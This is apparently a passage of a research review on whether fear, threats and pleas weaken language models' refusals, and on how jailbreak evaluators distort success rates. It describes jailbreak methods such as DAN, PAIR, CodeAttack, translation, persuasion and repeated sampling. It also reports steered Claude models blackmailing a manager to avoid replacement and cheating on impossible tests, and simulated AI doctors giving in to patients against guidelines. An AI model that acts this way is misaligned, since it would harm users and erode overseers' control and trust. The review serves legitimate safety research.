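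The experiment also sent each model the same 520 requests with every story, but its main significance test treats all the attempts as unrelated. Claude Haiku's 11 successes under stress could have come from just three requests, each sent with five stories. Reusing requests makes the comparison between stories fair, but 26,000 attempts provide much less evidence about other forbidden requests than 26,000 different requests would.

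A further analysis covers 59,800 attempts, in which 520 requests were each tried on the five open models in 23 settings (the 13 texts, longer versions of nine of them, and no story). After allowing for differences between models, the odds of success were 1.37 times as high with a stressful story as with none. The longer versions were no more effective than the shorter ones, so length is unlikely to explain the result. The analysis has no data from Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok or Mistral, so it cannot confirm the effect on them.

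Finally, users of a consumer chatbot normally can't write its system prompt, so they would have to put the frightening text in their own message, where a model may treat it differently.

### Questionnaires for a language model

Kuznetsov and colleagues also used five psychological questionnaires to measure how distressed the models appeared after each story. Two covered anxiety, and the others covered depression, stress and "sense of coherence", a measure of resilience. The researchers calculated the probability each model assigned to the possible answers to each question, such as "never" or "always", and combined these probabilities into a score, rather than asking the models to fill in the forms. They could do this only for the open models, because it requires access to those probabilities.

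A high score means the model's predictions resemble a distressed person's answers. Kuznetsov and colleagues say the score does not show that the model feels anything.

Across the 22 versions of the texts, each questionnaire had a correlation with the success rate of at least 0.70 in absolute value (negative for resilience). These correlations don't by themselves show that a model complies more often the more distressed it appears, because the versions form two groups. The ten stressful ones generally have high distress scores and success rates, and the other 12 have low ones. Anything that separates the two groups will correlate strongly with success, whether or not it is related to success within either group.

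This can be checked from the published figures. Labelling each version as stressful (1) or not (0) gives a correlation of 0.83 with success, higher than for any of the questionnaires. Among the ten stressful versions, all four distress questionnaires correlate negatively with success, from −0.08 to −0.78. Ten versions of five stories are too few to show that more distress reduces success, but there is no sign that it increases success.

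The longer version of the "military" story is the clearest exception to the supposed pattern. It scored highest of all 22 versions for depression and on both anxiety questionnaires, yet its success rate was 2.85%, the lowest of any stressful version. The longer autumn walk, which was meant to be relaxing, reached 3.04%.

Kuznetsov and colleagues suggest that the mixture of emotions matters more than the intensity of any one. Their example is the story labelled "ambush", which had high depression and anxiety scores and the highest success rate, 4.54% in its longer version. But the longer military story scored higher on both depression and anxiety, so that combination can't explain why "ambush" succeeded more often.

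They also report that the scores predict success across the 59,800 individual attempts. However, each combination of model and setting has a single score, which all 520 of its requests share. Five models and 23 settings therefore give only 115 scores, and sending more requests would not add any.

### Fear and distress in the user's message

In *EmoRSS*, Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026) put a statement of distress before each request, where a user would put it, and compared it with a calm statement of similar structure. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, the two models with the largest increases in *FreakOut-LLM*.

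Distress had almost no effect on compliance with harmful requests. Llama answered none of them, and Qwen answered only one, after the distressed statement. Both models were less helpful with harmless requests after the distressed statement than after the calm one. The share that received no real answer rose from 18.2% to 21.4% for Llama and from 5.7% to 22.9% for Qwen. In one case, Llama explained to a calm user how to write a fictional story involving deception, but refused the distressed user and suggested a mental health professional.

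This does not contradict *FreakOut-LLM*, because the final test included only 128 harmful requests, so a rise of one percentage point would have meant about one extra answer. A tester would need roughly 3,200 independent requests in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1.6% to 2.6%. Still, the test makes a large effect unlikely for these two models and this kind of sentence.

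Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, also found that negative emotion can make a model more cautious. They added negative emotional sentences to questions from three benchmarks, and the sentence that most changed the model's internal activity increased refusals by 30%. Two of the benchmarks test for needless refusals, so some of the extra refusals were probably mistakes.

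Speech allows a cleaner test because a speaker can change the emotion without changing the words. *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (2025) gave several audio models the same malicious instructions in different emotional tones. Some emotions led to far more unsafe responses than others, and moderate intensity, rather than the strongest, often carried the greatest risk.

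A user can also give fear as a reason to comply, as when a frightened patient begs for a scan. *SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had 19 models play emergency doctors told to follow clinical guidelines. Another model played patients who wanted a scan, antibiotics or opioids that the guidelines advised against. The patients argued for ten exchanges, using fear, other people's experiences, open challenges, confident assertions or supposed scientific studies.

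The AI doctors gave in during 35.1% to 39.3% of conversations, depending on the tactic, and none of the differences between tactics was significant. The rate varied far more between models, from 0% to 100%. Every patient used one of the five tactics, so it is impossible to tell whether fear worked better than simply asking ten times.

### Eleven ways of asking

The most favourable evidence for emotional wording as a jailbreak comes from *Say It Differently* (Panda and Rai, 2025). Panda and Rai rewrote 512 harmful requests from three collections in 11 styles, including fearful, pleading, compassionate and threatening. They tested 16 models, among them GPT-4o mini, Grok 4 and several sizes of Llama and Qwen. GPT-4.1 judged whether each response was unethical.

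Panda and Rai produced the styles in two ways. A template put the original request, word for word, inside a fixed sentence written in the chosen style. A contextual rewrite had GPT-4.1 reword the whole request in that style. For five of the models, the success rates on requests from the HarmBench collection were:

| Model | Original wording | Templates | Contextual rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.0% | 62.0% | 64.5% |
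| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.5% | 23.5% | 63.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.5% | 2.5% | 7.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9.0% | 11.5% | 28.0% |
| Grok 4 | 14.0% | 30.5% | 28.5% |

The study's headline increase of 57 percentage points comes from the Llama 3.2 3B rewrites. But the columns for templates and rewrites appear to count a request as answered if any of the 11 styles worked, whereas the original wording had only one chance. If each of 11 wordings had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one would succeed 43% of the time (1 − 0.95¹¹), even if no style was better than the original.

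Panda and Rai also give a success rate for each style, averaged over the models. Six of the 11 were:

| Style | MultiJail | JailbreakHub | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fearful | 6.9% | 12.8% | 13.2% |
| Curious | 6.9% | 12.2% | 13.8% |
| Compassionate | 6.7% | 11.3% | 12.2% |
| Sad | 5.2% | 11.1% | 9.8% |
| Pleading | 4.0% | 11.4% | 4.7% |
| Threatening | 3.2% | 9.7% | 2.8% |

Fearful, curious and compassionate wording worked best overall. Pleading worked much less well than fearful wording on two of the three collections, although both are emotional. Curious wording, which isn't distressing, worked about as well as fearful wording.

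These figures are useful only for ranking the styles, because they don't fit the results for individual models. On JailbreakHub, no style succeeds more than 12.8% of the time, yet the original wording averages 32% across the same 16 models. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, so the difference between the two figures doesn't measure a style's effect.

Even the ranking may reflect how direct each rewritten request is, rather than its emotion. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) worded 647 requests at three levels of directness and sent each version to Gemma 4 31B eight times. The model answered 52.6% of the requests at least once when the wording was indirect, but only 1.9% when it was blunt. In an example from Panda and Rai, the fearful rewrite turns a direct request into a hypothetical question, while the threatening one keeps it direct.

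Templates leave the request unchanged, so they avoid this problem, but the published ranking does not separate them from the rewrites. A fairer test of fear's effect would compare a fearful rewrite with an equally indirect one that expresses no emotion.

### Explicit threats

There is very little evidence on explicit threats, and it does not suggest that they work well. In Panda and Rai's study, threatening wording had the lowest success rate of the 11 styles on JailbreakHub and was among the three lowest on the other two collections. This fits the earlier results from the web forum experiment, where a threat reduced compliance, and from Zeng and colleagues' test of GPT-3.5.

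However, Panda and Rai's threat was as mild as the one in the forum experiment, since the user only said they would switch to another AI. Neither result shows what would happen if a user threatened to delete the model or said that somebody would die.

Other studies of threats did not measure whether they weaken refusals. Samancioglu used only permitted tasks. *Under Pressure* (2026) included a threat in coding tasks, but tested it in only 20 runs of a very small model. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) covered AI agents influencing one another, but not jailbreaking. In that study, coercion had smaller and less consistent effects than persuasion or deception when one agent sought another's approval.

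No published experiment appears to compare how recent models respond to forbidden requests with and without a serious threat, keeping everything else the same. Almost four years after DAN 5.0, the belief that a chatbot will break its rules to avoid "dying" still rests mainly on users' reports.

A threat describes a danger and also makes that danger depend on the model's answer. *FreakOut-LLM* suggests that the description alone may slightly increase compliance, so a good test would need more than one control prompt. One version could say that a fire is spreading through a building, another that the fire will spread unless the model answers, and a third could leave out the fire. Comparing the first two would measure the effect of the threat, and comparing the first and third would measure the effect of the frightening setting.

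## Why would a threat or a plea change what a model does?

A test with those three versions of the fire could show whether a threat works, but not why. Researchers have several explanations, and more than one may be right. A threat might resemble situations in which people usually give in. It might also make refusal look unhelpful, put the request in a setting that safety training never covered, or distract the model from what the user is asking for.

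### Learned social patterns

Meincke and colleagues favour an explanation based on training. Models learn to predict human writing, in which people defer to experts, return favours, keep their commitments and treat family more leniently than strangers. In doing so, they also learn that people often agree to a relative's request. Later training on people's ratings, which tend to reward polite and cooperative answers, may strengthen the tendency to give in.

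Meincke and colleagues call this the most plausible account but say they don't know exactly why persuasion works. They varied the prompts but not the training, so their experiment can't show which part of the training matters.

The idea that models pick up human habits from human writing can also fit almost any result. People often help someone in distress, but they may also offer comfort and ignore the question, as Llama did when it sent a distressed user to a mental health professional. The door-in-the-face technique is a stricter test because it raised compliance in the original experiment on people, so it should do the same in models. Jordan found that it raised compliance in Claude Opus 5 but lowered it in Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both models learned from human writing, so exposure to human habits can't be the whole explanation.

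### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two ways safety training can fail. An invented bookshop chatbot, trained to be helpful and never to give away a novel's ending, can illustrate both.

Suppose a chatbot has been trained to keep a novel's ending secret, and a customer asks it for one sentence about each of the twelve chapters. It can't do this without revealing the ending, so its training to follow instructions conflicts with its training to keep the secret. Wei and colleagues call this *competing objectives*. If the customer adds that they will fail an exam without the summary of chapter twelve, refusing looks even less helpful.

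Another customer asks for the ending in Welsh. The chatbot learned Welsh from its general training text, but all its examples of keeping endings secret were in English, so it reveals the ending. This is *mismatched generalisation*, in which a model's abilities extend to situations that its safety training doesn't cover. A threat could have the same effect if the safety training included few examples of users threatening to delete the model.

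Wei and colleagues used both ideas to design new jailbreaks for the leading models of 2023. One jailbreak imposed style rules that left little room for a refusal. When they reversed the rules, GPT-4 produced no forbidden content for any test request, so the content of the rules mattered, not just the extra text. They attribute DAN's success to its detailed instructions for playing the character and the label it required at the start of each answer. This explanation would hold even without the threat added in version 5.0.

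They also argued that larger models would not solve either problem. Size doesn't remove a conflict between objectives, and a larger model may gain abilities that its safety training doesn't cover. Jailbreaks have since become much harder to find, but this doesn't refute the argument, because developers have also changed their safety training and added other safeguards.

*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) extends the idea of mismatched generalisation to combined attacks. It hypothesises that a model may withstand several techniques separately but fail when an attacker combines them, because the combination is unlike anything in its safety training. If so, a threat could change what a model does when combined with a role-play, even if it has no effect alone.

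### Distraction

A vivid story might also draw processing away from the check on the request. This explanation makes different predictions from the others:

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Learned social patterns | Appeals that move people should usually move models in the same direction |
| Competing objectives | A danger that depends on the model's answer should work better than the same danger merely described |
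| Mismatched generalisation | Unfamiliar text should work with or without emotion, until the developer trains on similar examples |
| Distraction | Any absorbing text should work, including a pleasant one |

Two results count against the explanation that threats and pleas simply distract the model. Kuznetsov and colleagues found that relaxing stories had no effect on refusals, although they were also vivid, first-person and irrelevant to the request. When Miao and colleagues added distress to harmless requests, the models refused more of them, whereas a model that was merely checking requests less carefully should have refused fewer.

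### The same words in a different order

If emotional vocabulary were enough to change a model's behaviour, the words should work in any order. Santana and Vico tested this, though not with jailbreaks, in *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026). They gave the small model Qwen3.5 4B 50 tasks that relied on a command tool that always failed. They inserted a message after at least five failed attempts, once the model's predictions had become unusually uncertain.

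Santana and Vico wrote a message that acknowledged the difficulty, told the model that it had done nothing wrong and said it could stop. They also wrote an impersonal version of this reassurance, a version with the same words in random order, and two technical messages. They recorded how often the model gave up and measured its attention to the message, a number inside the model that reflects how heavily it weights earlier text when producing the next token.

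| Message | Gave up | Attention to the message |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | – |
| Technical, impersonal | 8% | 0.25 |
| Technical, first person | 12% | 0.30 |
| Reassuring, impersonal | 14% | 0.47 |
| Reassuring, first person | 36% | 0.43 |
| Reassuring, first person, scrambled | 8% | 0.55 |

The scrambled message received the most attention but didn't change the model's behaviour, so the effect depended on the message's meaning, not only on its words or the attention they received. Researchers disagree about how much attention weights explain.

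It is less clear which part of the meaning mattered. The reassuring message gave the model permission to stop, and Santana and Vico measured stopping, so the model may simply have followed the permission. The impersonal version also offered the option, but less directly, and they acknowledge that this could explain part of the gap.

The experiment contained no threats or forbidden requests, and giving up on a broken tool is very different from abandoning a refusal. To apply the method to jailbreaks, a tester could send the same forbidden request with a threat, with a scrambled version of the threat, and on its own.

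### Recognising harm without refusing

Researchers can also look inside a model. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. To find a pattern linked to harmful requests, researchers average the activations for many harmful prompts and subtract the average for harmless ones:

direction = average for harmful prompts − average for harmless prompts

The further a new prompt's activations lie in that direction, the more the model is treating it like the harmful examples.

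Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, used two such directions. They measured one at the end of the user's request, where it indicates whether the model recognises harm, and the other just before the answer begins, where it indicates whether the model is about to refuse. They then examined successful jailbreaks of Llama 3.1 8B and found three patterns:

| Jailbreak | Harm signal | Refusal signal |
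|---|---|---|
| DAN | Present | Suppressed |
| PAIR, in which another model rewrites the request | Suppressed | Present |
| CodeAttack, which hides the request in computer code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

DAN's pattern fits the competing objectives explanation, because the model detected the harm but didn't refuse. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) cites earlier work that similarly found that some jailbreaks weaken refusal without reversing the model's judgement of harm. CodeAttack's pattern fits mismatched generalisation, because the code kept the model from detecting the harm. PAIR fits neither explanation well, because the model answered even though the refusal signal was present.

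For DAN and PAIR, both signals were strong once the model had started writing its answer. Chua and colleagues argue that by then it was too late for the model to change its answer.

They treat DAN as an example of role-play and do not measure the effect of a threat, but their method could help distinguish between the explanations. If adding a threat lowers the refusal signal but not the harm signal, competing objectives would be a more likely explanation. If it lowers both, distraction or mismatched generalisation becomes more likely.

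### Changing an emotion inside a model

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic looked for representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion. They then averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the average across all 171.

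The emotion patterns responded to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one check, the researchers changed only the dose of a painkiller that a user reported taking, and the patterns changed as the dose went from safe to dangerous.

The researchers then changed the patterns directly, a technique called steering:

new activations = old activations + strength × emotion direction

They did this in two kinds of test. In one, the model played a company's assistant that was about to be replaced and had learned that the manager responsible was having an affair. In the other, it had to write code that passed a set of impossible tests, which it could do only by cheating. The table shows how often an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail in one such scenario, and how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated on one of the coding tasks:

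| Change to the activations | Blackmail | Cheating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| More "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Less "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| More "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Less "calm" | 66% | 100% |

This is strong evidence that the representations affect behaviour, because the researchers changed them while leaving the prompt alone. It is weaker evidence about threats typed by users, which may change the activations much less. Sofroniew and colleagues found more blackmail with prompts that activated "desperate" more strongly, but they compared only six versions of the prompt. They also did not test whether desperation makes a model answer forbidden requests.

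Steering towards "happy", "sad" or "calm" reduced blackmail, while making the model less "nervous" increased it. Steering towards "loving", "happy" or "calm" made the model more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear, so a calmer model is not necessarily safer in every way.

Sonnet 4.5 represents the current speaker's emotion separately from the other speaker's. In one transcript, a user wrote frantically, but the "calm" pattern became active when the model replied. So a panicking user doesn't necessarily put the model into a "panicked" state, and a threat to the model may work differently from a plea about the user.

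Sun and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B along a scale of arousal, from calm to agitated, and measured how often it refused a set of harmful requests. It refused 86.5% of them without steering, 93.5% when steered toward calm, and 59.5% when steered toward agitation.

Sun and colleagues suggest that agitation makes a model less likely to use typical refusal words such as "can't" and "sorry". These words have calmer and more negative associations than words that begin a helpful answer, such as "here", and the first few words of an answer can decide the rest. When the researchers stopped the model from adjusting the probabilities of 21 refusal words as it wrote, refusals fell from 86.5% to 26.0%. Doing the same to 21 random words had no effect. This shows that the model needs the refusal words to refuse, but not that emotional prompts work by making them less likely.

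Their explanation also predicts that a relaxing story would increase refusals, but Kuznetsov and colleagues did not find an increase. However, the models in that experiment already refused about 98% of the requests, so there was little room for one.

To measure how much of distress's effect on refusals a change in activations could explain, Miao and colleagues reversed the average shift that distress had produced in the activations linked to refusal. Qwen3 8B's refusal rate for distressed but harmless requests fell only from 22.9% to 18.8%, which undid about a quarter of the rise that distress had caused. Reversing the shift ten times as strongly lowered the rate to 7.3%, but a correction that large is better evidence of how to reduce refusals than of what distress had done.

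### None of this requires fear

A model that predicts what a frightened character will do next needs some representation of fear, but it doesn't have to be afraid, just as a novelist can write a frightened character while feeling calm. The other explanations, a conflict between two kinds of training or a gap in one of them, don't require the model to feel anything either.

Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" for patterns of behaviour modelled on human emotions, and say that these do not imply subjective experience. Santana and Vico also make no claim about experience, and Kuznetsov and colleagues say the same of their questionnaire scores. Meincke and colleagues, however, state that language models lack subjective experience, although their experiment did not test this.

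### Models that reason before they answer

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. How much this should help depends on which explanation is right. If mismatched generalisation is the problem, reasoning could help a lot. The bookshop chatbot might translate the Welsh question into English as it reasons, recognise that it asks for the ending, and apply the rule it learned. Reasoning should also help if distraction is the problem, because the model can restate the request without the story around it.

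When objectives compete, the result depends on which one the developer has trained the model to put first. Reasoning may help the chatbot identify that chapter twelve contains the ending, but it may also lead the chatbot to justify an exception for the exam.

Learned social patterns could lead a model to comply or to resist, since people give in to pressure but also resist it when they recognise a tactic. Some models in Meincke and colleagues' experiment recognised the tactic and resisted. Persuasion still worked on those models overall, and Meincke and colleagues conclude that the susceptibility lies below the level of explicit reasoning. Their experiment can't establish this, because it didn't test one model on the same prompts with reasoning switched on and off.

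A model's written reasoning may not reveal what is affecting it. When Sofroniew and colleagues made Sonnet 4.5 less calm, its reasoning on the coding task filled with capital letters and interruptions. Making it more desperate led it to cheat just as often as making it less calm did, but its reasoning showed no clear sign of emotion.

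## Who decides that an attack succeeded, and how much does that change the result?

The evaluator decides, and changing the evaluator can reverse a result. An experiment from October 2026 used two evaluators on responses from the same set. Translating forbidden requests into languages such as Zulu had a success rate of 96.0% when measured with a list of refusal phrases, but 2.7% when a language model scored the answers. Persuasion ranked seventh of eight attacks by the phrase list and first by the model's scores.

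### Three kinds of evaluator

The simplest evaluator is a list of refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses 30 phrases and counts a response as a success if it contains none of them, has at least ten characters and isn't an error message. This check takes little compute and gives the same result every time for the same response, but it counts a response that changes the subject as a success and one that apologises before complying as a failure.

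*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) compared a phrase list with the majority verdict of three experts on 100 responses. Of the attacks that the experts judged to have failed, the list counted 53.2% as successes. The published error rates imply 38 successes by the experts' verdict, 66 by the phrase list, and 36 by GPT-4, which rated the same responses from 1 to 10.

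A trained classifier is a model trained on examples to give one kind of verdict. The HarmBench classifier, which Kuznetsov and colleagues used, takes a description of the harmful behaviour and the response, and outputs yes or no. Its accuracy can depend on the model under test. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) reported false-positive rates from 1% for GPT-4o to 43% for a model with a defence called circuit breaking. Some of the false positives were responses that contained only questions for the user, and others were stories with no usable harmful content.

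The remaining option is to give a general-purpose language model the request, the response and written scoring criteria. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six evaluators with human labels on 400 responses. StrongREJECT, which uses written criteria, matched the human labels on 89.5% of responses, and the HarmBench classifier matched them on 88.3%. JADES, which divides the forbidden request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, did best, at 92.3%.

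### The StrongREJECT score

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, designed a score for how much a response helps an attacker:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

*Refused* is 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it doesn't, and any refusal gets an overall score of 0. *Specific* and *convincing* are each rated from 1 to 5, then converted to a scale from 0 to 1 by subtracting 1 and dividing by 4.

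Suppose a customer asks the bookshop chatbot who the murderer is, and it replies that one of the two sisters did it and that a letter in chapter three gives her away. An evaluator might rate this reply 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness, which are rescaled to 0.75 and 0.5. The score is then (1 − 0) × (0.75 + 0.5) / 2, or 0.625. If the chatbot says only that it would love to spoil the book, both ratings are 1 and the score is 0, although a phrase list would count the reply as a success.

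The chatbot would also score 0.625 if it had made up the sisters, because a convincing answer can be false. O'Brien and colleagues instead used a version that rates correctness, where 5 means someone following the answer would almost certainly succeed. That version works only if the evaluator knows the right answer.

Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 responses. On a scale from 0 to 1, the phrase list scored responses an average of 0.48 higher than people did, while StrongREJECT scored them 0.01 higher. The phrase list also tended to rank the jailbreaks in the wrong order. Its ranking had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, compared with 0.85 for StrongREJECT's.

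A jailbreak can make a model's answers worse. Souly and colleagues applied 37 jailbreaks to forbidden requests on a model without safety training, and to ordinary exam questions on GPT-4o. In both cases, the jailbreaks that best prevented refusals in other tests tended to lower the quality of the answers. A judge that only checks for refusal phrases therefore gives high scores to attacks that often produce useless text.

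### Eight attacks, three verdicts

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran the October experiment. They tried eight attacks on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B, using the same 50 forbidden requests each time. Their evaluators were a phrase list, a classifier trained on people's preferences between pairs of responses, and Qwen3-30B applying the StrongREJECT criteria, with any score above 0.5 counting as a success. The table gives the share of requests that succeeded, averaged over the three models:

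| Attack | Phrase list | Classifier | Scored criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR (another model refines the request) | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting (the target model rephrases the request) | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| DeepInception (layers of science fiction) | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| GCG (a computed string added to the request) | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
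| AutoDAN (prompts evolved by a program) | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Examples of compliance before the request | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
| No attack | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

The columns don't show which attack is best, because persuasion had five attempts at each request while a plain request had one.

To find out what had gone wrong with translation, Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 Vicuna responses that had gone to the classifier. In 31 of them, Vicuna had only translated the request back into English. For instance, when asked for a letter making false accusations to somebody's employer, it returned a clumsy paraphrase of the request. Such a response doesn't help the user, but it contains no refusal phrase either. The classifier counted 40 of the 50 responses as successes, so it must have been wrong about at least 21 of the 31 translations. Souly and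 colleagues had found similarly empty answers when they sent GPT-4 requests in Scots Gaelic.

Reading the responses settled that case, but the disagreement alone would not have. The classifier may have missed real successes among the persuasive prompts, or Qwen3-30B may have scored responses too high. There is some reason to suspect the latter, because Qwen3-30B had also written the persuasive prompts, the StrongREJECT instructions call for the higher rating when the evaluator is unsure, and only the best of five responses counted. Vicuna's responses to persuasion received a perfect average score of 1.0, which is surprising for such a small model.

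Neither evaluator is always stricter than the other. The classifier found far more successes than the scored criteria did for translation, but none for DeepInception. Two evaluators can disagree without either being wrong if one measures whether the model broke its rules and the other measures whether it gave useful help. To identify errors, people have to label individual responses under a stated definition.

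### Evaluators that miss successes

An evaluator can also make a vulnerable model look safe. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, had eight language models use the same instructions to sort the same 900 responses into refusal, evasion, compliance and gibberish. The share labelled as compliance ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. The three smallest models often labelled harmful answers as evasion, especially when the attack had put the answer inside a story. People who labelled a sample gave an estimate of 27.1%, which is closer to the higher figures.

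On another 900 responses, Llama 3.1 8B classified none as compliant. Its labels still matched those of Bin Safi's reference model on 78.0% of them, because most were obvious refusals. An evaluator can therefore have high overall agreement without ever detecting a successful attack. When a threat is part of a role-play, as in DAN, the fictional setting could lead a small evaluator to wrongly report that the threat had failed.

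Some testers use several evaluators to avoid relying on one. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) counts a jailbreak only if at least four of five models from different companies classify the response as harmful. This removes many false positives, but it can discard borderline successes, and the five models may all make the same mistake. One model in an earlier panel of three confirmed 99% to 100% of the candidates, so its votes added almost no information.

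### What a success rate estimates

Even with a perfect evaluator, some pairs of success rates would not be comparable. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) explains why by comparing jailbreak tests with clinical trials.

Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, compared with 40% on the standard treatment. Doctors use these figures to estimate survival among patients outside the trial. If the researchers had instead measured survival after two years for the new treatment and after three for the standard one, the new treatment could look better just because its patients had had less time to die, and adding more patients would not fix this.

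A jailbreak's success rate is an estimate of a quantity that depends on the attacker's goals (which forbidden requests count), the conditions (such as the model's settings and the number of attempts) and the definition of success. Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for comparing rates. The first is *conceptual coherence*, which means that the quantities being estimated must be worth comparing. A two-year survival rate and a three-year survival rate, for example, would not meet this requirement. The second is *measurement validity*, which means that the test must measure those quantities accurately.

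A test can fail the second requirement before the model answers. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten supposedly forbidden political requests from an earlier benchmark against OpenAI's policy and found that answering would clearly break the policy in only one case. Seven were borderline and two were permitted.

### Repeated sampling and temperature

Attack success rates often can't be meaningfully compared because the attacks were given different numbers of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier study in which varying a model's sampling settings succeeded on 89% of requests, while GCG succeeded on 31%. The researchers in that study drew 392 responses per request for the first method and one for GCG. If each response has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%.

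Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 plain requests to Llama 2 13B Chat and drew 49 responses to each at every setting, to separate the effect of the settings from the effect of extra attempts. About 20% of individual responses succeeded at most settings, and this rate changed only at the highest temperatures. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts rose with temperature.

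The two measures can differ because a higher temperature spreads the successes over more requests. For example, if two of ten requests always succeed at a low temperature and the other eight never do, both measures are 20%. If each request succeeds in 20% of attempts at a high temperature, the share of successful responses is still 20%, but each request has a more than 99.99% chance (1 − 0.8⁴⁹) of succeeding at least once in 49 attempts.

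Repeating a plain request can work about as often as using an elaborate jailbreak. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0, 83% succeeded at least once. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had scored 88% on that model. The studies used different evaluators, so the five-point gap means little, but the 83% result shows why a fair comparison must give the plain request as many attempts as the jailbreak.

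The ranking of two attacks reversed when Nguyen and colleagues changed how many responses each could use per request. On Vicuna, the rewriting attack first beat DeepInception by 64% to 32%, but it could use up to 25 responses per request while DeepInception could use only one. When both could use at most five, DeepInception won by 66% to 16%. The change also reduced rewriting's starting points from five to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

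### Does model A resist emotional prompts better than model B?

The claim that model A resists emotional prompts better than model B can mean that A answers fewer forbidden requests when the prompt is emotional, or that emotion raises A's rate of answering them by less. The two meanings can rank the same models in opposite order. In the experiment by Kuznetsov and colleagues, Qwen3 8B complied less than half as often as Llama 3.1 8B after a stressful story, but stress raised Qwen's compliance rate by more.

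A coherent comparison of two models requires using one definition of a successful attack and giving both models the same requests, emotional text, control prompts and number of attempts. Both developers' policies should also forbid the requests, because if only one developer forbids them, the other's model may be answering as intended.

Measurement validity depends on how the evaluator handles each model's responses:

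reported rate = detection rate × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

The detection rate is the share of real successes that the evaluator counts, and the false-positive rate is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models both truly comply half the time, and the evaluator is right about 80% of each model's responses. Yet it reports 46% for model A and 60% for model B. Their figures imply these counts for every 100 responses:

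| | Real successes counted | Failures wrongly counted | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 38 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 46% |
| Model B | 45 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 60% |

The choice of evaluator can also change the results for real models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak that scored 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet when judged by a set of rules, but 64% and 36% when judged by ChatGPT. *MultiBreak* (2026) found that two recent evaluators' success rates differed by about 30% for both DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B.

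A control prompt removes part of this problem. If the evaluator's error rates are the same with and without the emotional text, then:

reported change = (detection rate − false-positive rate) × true change

In the example, the difference in brackets is 0.6 for both models (0.76 − 0.16 for A and 0.90 − 0.30 for B). If emotion raised each model's true compliance by 10 points, the measured rise would be 6 points for both. The false gap between the models would disappear, but the evaluator would still understate the effect of emotion.

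Emotional prompts may change the error rates, however. A model that responds to a frightened user with sympathy and a helpline number may never use a refusal phrase. An evaluator that only checks for a list of such phrases would count this response as a jailbreak, making the more sympathetic model look less safe. Other evaluators may react to the tone of an answer. In a separate test by Nguyen and colleagues, three small models rated the quality of ordinary answers from 1 to 10. Rewriting the answers in a fearful tone, which was intended to keep the information the same, lowered the average rating by 0.44 to 1.95 points.

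Small effects are especially vulnerable to classifier errors. A one-point rise in the false-positive rate could produce nearly all of the one-point increase that Kuznetsov and colleagues reported for stress. Their classifier was not given the stories, but a story may still have affected its errors by changing how a model worded its answer. Evaluators can also differ widely when successes are rare. In *Escaping Alignment* (2026), the HarmBench classifier labeled 0.3% of 12 million responses from Qwen2.5 3B unsafe, while another evaluator labeled 4.4% of the same responses unsafe.

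To check for such errors, people would have to label responses from both models, with and without the emotional text. A small random sample would not be enough. Claude Haiku had 11 reported successes in 2,600 attempts under stress, so 100 random responses would probably include none of them. It would be better to label every response the evaluator counts as a success, plus a large random sample of the rest to find successes it missed.

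## What does one refusal, or one success, show about a model?

Even with a perfect evaluator, one refusal is very weak evidence about a model, because it could come from a model that never answers the request or from one that usually does. One success is better evidence, because it proves that the model can answer. It doesn't show how often the model answers, whether the same prompt works for other requests, or how much harm the answer could do.

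### Many attempts at a small chance

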